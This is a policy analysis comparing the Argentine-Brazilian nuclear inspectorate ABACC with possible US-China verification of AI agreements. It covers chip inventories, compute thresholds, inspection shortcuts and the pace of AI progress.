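In February 2004, two months before the standoff at Resende, President George W. Bush proposed that countries sell nuclear equipment only to states that had signed an additional protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which Argentina and Brazil had belonged since the 1990s, debated stricter rules for years. It decides by consensus, so either country could block a rule that shut it out.

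In 2011 the group agreed on new rules for enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer must have full-scope safeguards and an additional protocol. "Pending this", it can instead qualify by applying appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA that include a regional system of accounting for nuclear material. The Quadripartite Agreement fits that description, though the rules do not name it.

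Critics take the words "pending this" to mean that the exception is temporary, and complain that Argentina and Brazil have treated it as permanent. Defenders see the exception as recognition that ABACC and the IAEA together provide assurance comparable to a protocol. The wording supports the critics, because "pending" implies that a protocol is still expected. But the group set no deadline, and it must have known that Brazil was in no hurry. The exception probably matters more as a symbol than for trade, because both countries had already developed their own enrichment technology.

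### Whether ABACC is a shield

The critics' larger charge, that ABACC shields its members from stricter checks, is partly true. Without a two-country inspectorate, Argentina and Brazil would have had no claim to special treatment under the suppliers' rules and a much weaker answer to governments that urged them to sign.

ABACC is also a poor substitute for the protocol, because it mostly checks what the two countries declare. Some of its defenders admit that it cannot yet give assurance about undeclared plants. They would rather solve this with sampling that can detect traces of enrichment and reprocessing than by giving inspectors wider powers. Such sampling would help, but inspectors can take samples only where they are allowed to go.

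Defenders of the arrangement have good reason to say that Argentina and Brazil are not lightly inspected. ABACC and the IAEA both check all the declared material in the two countries, including some on a military base, and the IAEA has never reported a diversion. A country with an Additional Protocol but only one inspectorate may well see fewer inspectors than either of them.

Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, called in 2021 for safeguards that match the two countries' nuclear programmes, which had grown a great deal since 1991. He has also praised ABACC, crediting it during a visit to its headquarters with "a key role in regional stability", according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*. These positions are compatible because ABACC does the job it was given in 1991 well, but Brazil now has an industrial enrichment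 plant and a reactor for a submarine, and the protocol was designed for questions that ABACC's founders hardly considered.

### Changes of government

ABACC has outlasted every president who helped to create it. Collor resigned in December 1992 while facing impeachment, when the Secretariat was five months old. Both countries have since had governments of the left and the right, often at different times. In 2024 and 2025 Argentina's Javier Milei and Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva were openly hostile to each other, yet ABACC went on inspecting at its usual pace. It evidently no longer depends on friendship between the presidents, though it may have at first.

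Careless talk about nuclear weapons has not disrupted the arrangement either. In September 2025 Brazil's minister of mines and energy, Alexandre Silveira, said that the country might one day need nuclear weapons to guarantee its defence, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. He was speaking of the distant future, and Brazil's constitution permits only peaceful nuclear activities. Eight months later Brazil told the NPT conference that it had permanently renounced nuclear weapons, and described ABACC as the core of its safeguards. In August 2026 ABACC was still promoting itself as a regional model, presenting its experience to a conference of safeguards specialists in Texas (ABACC, 2026).

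Silveira made his remark at a ceremony for new directors of Brazil's nuclear safety authority. The authority is likely to affect ABACC more than the remark will. Brazil created it by splitting off the regulatory arm of CNEN, which keeps research and development. If the authority also takes over CNEN's seat on ABACC's Commission, ABACC will have one less conflict of interest. The authority will license the navy's plants on land, including the prototype, but not the reactor on board the submarine, which the navy's own agency will license.

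In its May 2026 statement, Brazil also raised a newer worry, that verification would suffer gravely if governments began to treat safeguarded nuclear plants as legitimate targets. A country that tells inspectors exactly where its centrifuges are has to trust that nobody will use the information to bomb them. ABACC can do little to reduce this risk, because Argentina and Brazil do not fear air attack from each other, and the IAEA has to hold much of the same information.

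A disagreement between the two members would endanger ABACC more than any of this. Argentina has no nuclear submarine to protect, so it would give up less by accepting the Additional Protocol. If Argentina alone brought a protocol into force, the IAEA would have wider rights there than in Brazil, and Brazil could no longer present its refusal as part of a common position.

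## Whether a two-country agency could verify AI agreements sooner

No published study seems to have applied ABACC's design to AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) cites the Quadripartite Agreement, but its subject is nuclear arms control as a whole. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the 1987 American-Soviet missile treaty as its example of better inspection methods making a deal possible. Judging whether ABACC is a useful model therefore requires comparing its record with proposals written without it in mind.

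The obvious candidates for a two-country agency are the United States and China, whose companies do most of the leading work on AI. This would be much harder for them than for Argentina and Brazil, because each treats the other as its main rival. The case for an agency also depends heavily on what the two countries agree to, which could be anything from warning each other about accidents to banning the training of more powerful systems.

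### Two countries or many

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of AI smarter than humans because it could wipe out humanity. As many countries as possible would join the agreement, and an Executive Council would run it, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

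A 2025 analysis suggests that two countries would not be enough for long. It estimates that if only the United States stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would have that long to bring in everyone else, by offering benefits such as access to computing or, if that failed, by imposing sanctions.

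The American government prefers to deal with China alone. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His government had already agreed to hold talks with Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also favour two-country talks, but want them to remain a modest exchange of technical practice and not become arms control. Two governments can arrange such an exchange quickly, partly because there is very little to verify.

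China officially prefers a wider body. In September a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether the talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the United Nations should be the main channel, though China was willing to keep talking to the Americans, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

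Including more than two countries would have practical advantages. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ABACC checks a delivery by comparing the sender's records with the receiver's. If the sender is in a third country, a two-country agency has only the receiver's records. Wasil and colleagues (2024), who studied earlier security agreements for lessons about AI, also warn that treaties between two states are fragile. When Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, the treaty had no third member to keep the inspections going.

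Two countries are enough for an agreement to warn each other about accidents or compare safety tests, but not for a ban. Argentina's promise not to build a bomb was worth having whatever Chile did, whereas an American promise to stop training more powerful AI loses much of its value if a company in a third country keeps training it.

Scher and colleagues are probably right that a ban should start with two countries and add others. ABACC's history seems to support this, because the agency began with two countries and later worked with the IAEA. But the IAEA was already more than 30 years old by then, and AI has no equivalent inspectorate. The United States and China would have to enlarge their own council or help build a new body. It would also help if they wrote rules that other countries could adopt, since Argentina and Brazil had to rewrite theirs once the IAEA became a party.

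### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as more about establishing a forum for talks than about producing results. Trump visited Beijing two years later. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

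China's commerce ministry said the first talks under this agreement took place in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each side alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

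Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, and the two governments published almost identical commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese State Council's text. Both texts establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The American text promises another round of talks "by" November, and the Chinese text says "in" November. Argentine and Brazilian experts began by writing common rules, but the United States and China haven't yet agreed on what to call their dialogue. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term AI, and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue.

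Later reports go further than the official texts. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but does not say what they are.

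| Reported step | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Government talks on AI | Both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
| Another round of talks in November 2026 | Both governments announced it, but it is unclear whether it took place |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, as something he expected |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent, speaking for the American side |
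| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports only |

None of these steps involves an inspection. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Six months after their presidents' request, Argentina and Brazil had exchanged lists of all their nuclear plants and material, while the United States and China had agreed to keep talking six months after the Beijing visit. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

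### A chip balance

An agreement with real limits would need something for inspectors to count. Harack et al. and Scher et al. both choose chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. Chips are physical objects, while the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide.

The bookkeeping would look familiar to an ABACC inspector. Suppose that a company starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sells or scraps 500. (These figures are invented.) The number that should be there at the end of the year is:

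10,000 + 2,000 − 500 = 11,500

Inspectors find 11,480 chips, so 20 are missing. In one way this is easier to interpret than a gap in a uranium account. Measurement errors can explain a small amount of missing uranium, but chips come in whole numbers, so the gap should be zero. Someone has lost, stolen, scrapped or miscounted 20 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price the missing chips would be worth about $625,000, so the owner would probably want to find them too.

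How much they matter to an agreement depends on what they could do. Scher and colleagues measure a training run by the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic, that it takes. They would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10^22. Suppose that each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly half of an H100's peak speed. Then:

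time needed = operations ÷ (number of chips × 5 × 10^14 per second)

| | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 missing chips | 12 days | 3 years and 2 months |
| The 11,480 chips that inspectors found | 29 minutes | 2 days |

Breaking the ban would take more than three years with the missing chips, but could take only a weekend with the chips that the inspectors counted correctly. A second count on Monday would not detect the violation, because the number of chips would be the same.

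Inspectors can learn more from nuclear material than from AI chips, because enriching the material or using it in a reactor changes it. A chip that has trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that has answered customers' questions. The model itself is a file, which its owner can copy without anything going missing from the inventory.

A count still helps because it limits how much computing power a country can hide. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need almost four years to reach 10^24 operations. The weak point is the opening inventory. A government could leave several thousand chips off its first list, and later counts would still match the records. The IAEA had the same worry about Argentina and Brazil, and it compared their declarations with figures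 for uranium production. For chips, Scher and colleagues suggest supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

Some chips would be outside both countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. An inspector could count every chip in China and still miss those a Chinese company was renting in a third country.

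### What inspectors could verify today

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether governments could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
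| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that hands over knowledge or chips has to accept some risk that the other will misuse them.

By these ratings, the United States and China have started with measures from both ends of the table. They can already compare methods for testing models, which is a form of knowledge sharing. The understanding that Bessent described on military decisions belongs in the bottom row. To verify it, an inspector would have to examine secret software and procedures to establish that a person would be involved when a decision was made, and no armed forces are likely to allow that. The incident channel is easy to set up but depends on honest reporting,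 because neither side can yet detect an incident that the other conceals.

The extra five years would make the most difference to rules on what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which companies would install simple, single-purpose devices in their data centres to provide evidence of what the chips had done. The two governments would also build a data centre that both had checked thoroughly, to test sensitive information without revealing it to the other side. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Harack and colleagues assume difficult conditions, including training spread over many small data centres and armed forces that use AI for secret work, so an agreement that left out military sites might be ready sooner.

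Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-proof monitoring devices. Their methods for tracking chips and checking how they are used draw partly on an earlier survey by Scher and Thiergart. The search for hidden chips would rely mostly on ordinary detective work. In 2025, the group judged that its plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out immediately.

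These two assessments, which share Scher as a co-author, appear to conflict mostly because they differ on how much intrusion governments would tolerate. Harack and colleagues want checks that protect secrets, while Scher and colleagues would put inspectors next to the machines because they think the alternative may be human extinction. Verification could begin within months if both governments agreed with Scher and colleagues about the danger, but neither has said anything to suggest that it does.

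Permanent inspectors have a near precedent, since ABACC kept people at Brazil's Angra 2 power station almost continuously for several months in 2024. Data centres may need them, because surprise visits would work less well there than in an enrichment plant. Brazil's naval plant may delay inspectors by two hours, which is probably too short a time to rearrange the pipes, but a data centre operator could stop a program and delete its files in that time.

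### Whether ABACC's shortcuts would work

ABACC probably saved the most time by borrowing inspectors from the national authorities. The United States and China both have officials with some of the right skills. The US Commerce Department tests AI models and enforces export controls, and the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews AI services before companies release them to the public. But neither government seems to have people trained to inspect another country's data centres, and most of the experts work for private companies.

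The best part of ABACC's method is that it borrows plant specialists as inspectors, who notice things like an extra pipe. This would work less well for AI because the specialists work for competing private companies. An engineer from an American AI company who inspected a Chinese competitor's data centre would take what they learned back to their own employer. The two governments could still lend technicians to count chips and check seals. For inspections closer to the models, they would need government employees who had agreed not to join an AI company for some years, and recruiting them would take time.

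Existing records would also help less. When Argentina and Brazil exchanged inventories, many of their operators had kept books for IAEA inspectors for years. AI companies presumably know where their chips are, since each costs about as much as a car, but they keep those records for their accountants, not for a foreign government. The United States knows something about China's stock because it licenses the sale of certain chips there, but that information covers less and less of the stock. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence, while China built up its own production.

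Companies would object that listing their chips would reveal their plans to competitors. Armed forces would object more strongly and might refuse to list anything. The Bilateral Agreement settled this question for Argentina and Brazil by covering military nuclear work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, so that inspectors have less reason to enter those sites. This is good advice for new data centres, but it doesn't help with chips already on military bases.

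The shortcut most likely to work is a trial inspection before a treaty. Trump and Xi could each let the other's officials count the chips in one data centre. The officials would learn how to read thousands of serial numbers without switching off the servers, and what to do about a chip that is away for repair. A partial precedent exists in the visits American officials have made for years to Chinese companies to check how they use controlled American goods. China's commerce ministry arranges these visits and has sometimes delayed them.

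A trial might be harder to arrange in the United States than in China. Menem and Collor could give orders to state nuclear bodies, and Xi can put heavy pressure on a Chinese company, but an American president would need either a willing company or a law. Congress took until October 1998, about 18 months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, to pass the law that opened private chemical plants to OPCW inspectors. Geopolitechs quotes an American description of the AI companies' cooperation with their own government as entirely "voluntary", so a trial would probably have to start with a company that volunteers.

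A separate agency between the governments would not save time at the start. Argentina and Brazil were already checking each other's accounts before ABACC existed, and creating it took another year and a half. ABACC helped later, by settling discrepancies without accusations. Such an agency would be useful for a problem like the 20 missing chips, which are probably a clerical error, but American and Chinese officials would be even quicker than Argentine and Brazilian ones to suspect something worse.

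An American-Chinese agency would have the same veto problem as ABACC, without the IAEA to fall back on. If its governing body needed unanimity, either country could block a finding, and no other inspectorate could issue one. Both governments would therefore keep relying on their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft supports separate verification by each country alongside joint verification.

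The jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose might protect secrets better than a joint staff would. Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels because a visitor might learn something from their shape. An inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the whole product, so it makes sense to give that part of the work to a machine that reports only whether the rules were followed. The two governments would then have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the machine, which would take a long time because their engineers would expect to find tampering.

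### When the two sides are competing

Bachelin Sena (2026) considers whether ABACC's design could work in a field where countries compete for profit. His paper for the Argentine Council for International Relations (CARI), *Hacia una autonomía estratégica regional*, is about lithium, niobium and seabed minerals. He attributes ABACC's success to protection from political swings, long-serving experts, equal inspection of both sides, and a vital interest that both countries shared. An English version of the argument, CEBRI's *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, warns that these conditions do not fit minerals neatly, because each country wants the larger share of the money.

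They do not fit the American-Chinese talks on AI neatly either. The talks began inside a trade negotiation, where a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt them, so they were not protected from politics. CEBRI's version gives slightly too much credit for ABACC's resilience to its distance from the foreign ministries, since both ministries have a seat on ABACC's Commission. When an operator refused to cooperate, the foreign ministry's member helped get the matter to the president. An AI agency would need the same kind of access, but it should not have to operate within trade negotiations.

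China and the United States do better on lasting contacts between experts. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have been involved in unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). More than 30 people attended the thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) says the participants worked on a scale of AI risks and on what each side means by "loss of control". This resembles the way ABACC began, if VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* is right that scientists designed the inspections and officials later turned them into policy. However, many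 of the South American scientists worked for the bodies that ran the plants, whereas people from universities and think tanks can agree on definitions but cannot give inspectors access to a data centre.

Equal inspection is difficult when one side is ahead, because the leader has more to reveal. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. China has reason to be cautious because it is behind. Brazil's nuclear officials resisted a freeze until they had caught up with Argentina, and Chinese officials could easily see a limit on AI training the same way.

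For competitive fields, Bachelin Sena replaces the shared vital interest with gains for both sides. He would begin with small pilot projects and have technical directors serve staggered five-year terms that do not coincide with elections. The pilots and long terms would suit an AI agency well. The gains are a bigger problem, since China would most obviously want chips from the United States. Bessent left export controls out of his proposal, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep them out of negotiations. The remaining gains are early warnings and better safety tests, which are worth having but are a small reward for letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

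CEBRI's examples suggest that even Argentina and Brazil are slow when money is involved. Their planned joint satellite to monitor the South Atlantic is now due for launch in 2027, years late. In late 2025 they were still negotiating the next stage of a Brazilian research reactor, more than a decade after the project began. Both projects have been slow even though the two countries had the example of ABACC, the nuclear inspectorate they set up so quickly.

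### Two years of AI progress

ABACC took two years to get from the first request for common rules to a working Secretariat. Nuclear technology hardly changed in that time, but AI is moving much faster. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems had gone from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions in only three years.

AI progress could also speed up, because AI can help with AI research. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI would automate that research ranged from 2028 to 2033, and they think much more capable systems might follow within months or a couple of years. Even if progress only doubled in speed, AI would advance as much during two years of negotiation as it would have in four years at the earlier rate, and as much during five years of developing verification devices as it would have in ten.

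Faster progress would make any fixed limit go out of date, though it would not make chips harder to count. Suppose better methods let a developer train the same model with a tenth of the computing. To have the same effect, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 operations to 10^23. Someone with the 20 missing chips could then break the ban in about four months instead of three years, and inspectors who had treated those chips as a minor discrepancy would have to start looking for them. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods, but that is much harder to verify than a number of chips. They propose interviewing researchers, and think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

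An AI agency would therefore have to revise its rules far more often than ABACC has. This is a good argument for letting a small council make the revisions, and against requiring a new US Senate vote for each one. ABACC and the IAEA were still negotiating inspection arrangements for some plants after almost ten years of cooperation. If an AI agency took that long, owners would have discarded their chips before it had negotiated access to them.

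Other countries catching up is just as much of a problem. Scher and colleagues estimated that the next developer would catch up a couple of years after an American-Chinese halt began. ABACC took almost three and a half years from the first request to finish checking the material that the IAEA did not already cover, even though both countries had kept nuclear accounts for decades. If the United States and China took as long, a company elsewhere could overtake them before their inspectors finished the first count.

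The United States and China could save some of that time by starting before they agree on anything. Argentina and Brazil needed each other's consent for almost every step, but either the United States or China could now begin designing monitoring devices and registering its own chips without the other. Harack and colleagues recommend such early research because it would make later agreements cheaper and less of a threat to security. The research would also be useful to a body with more member countries if the two governments never set up their own agency.
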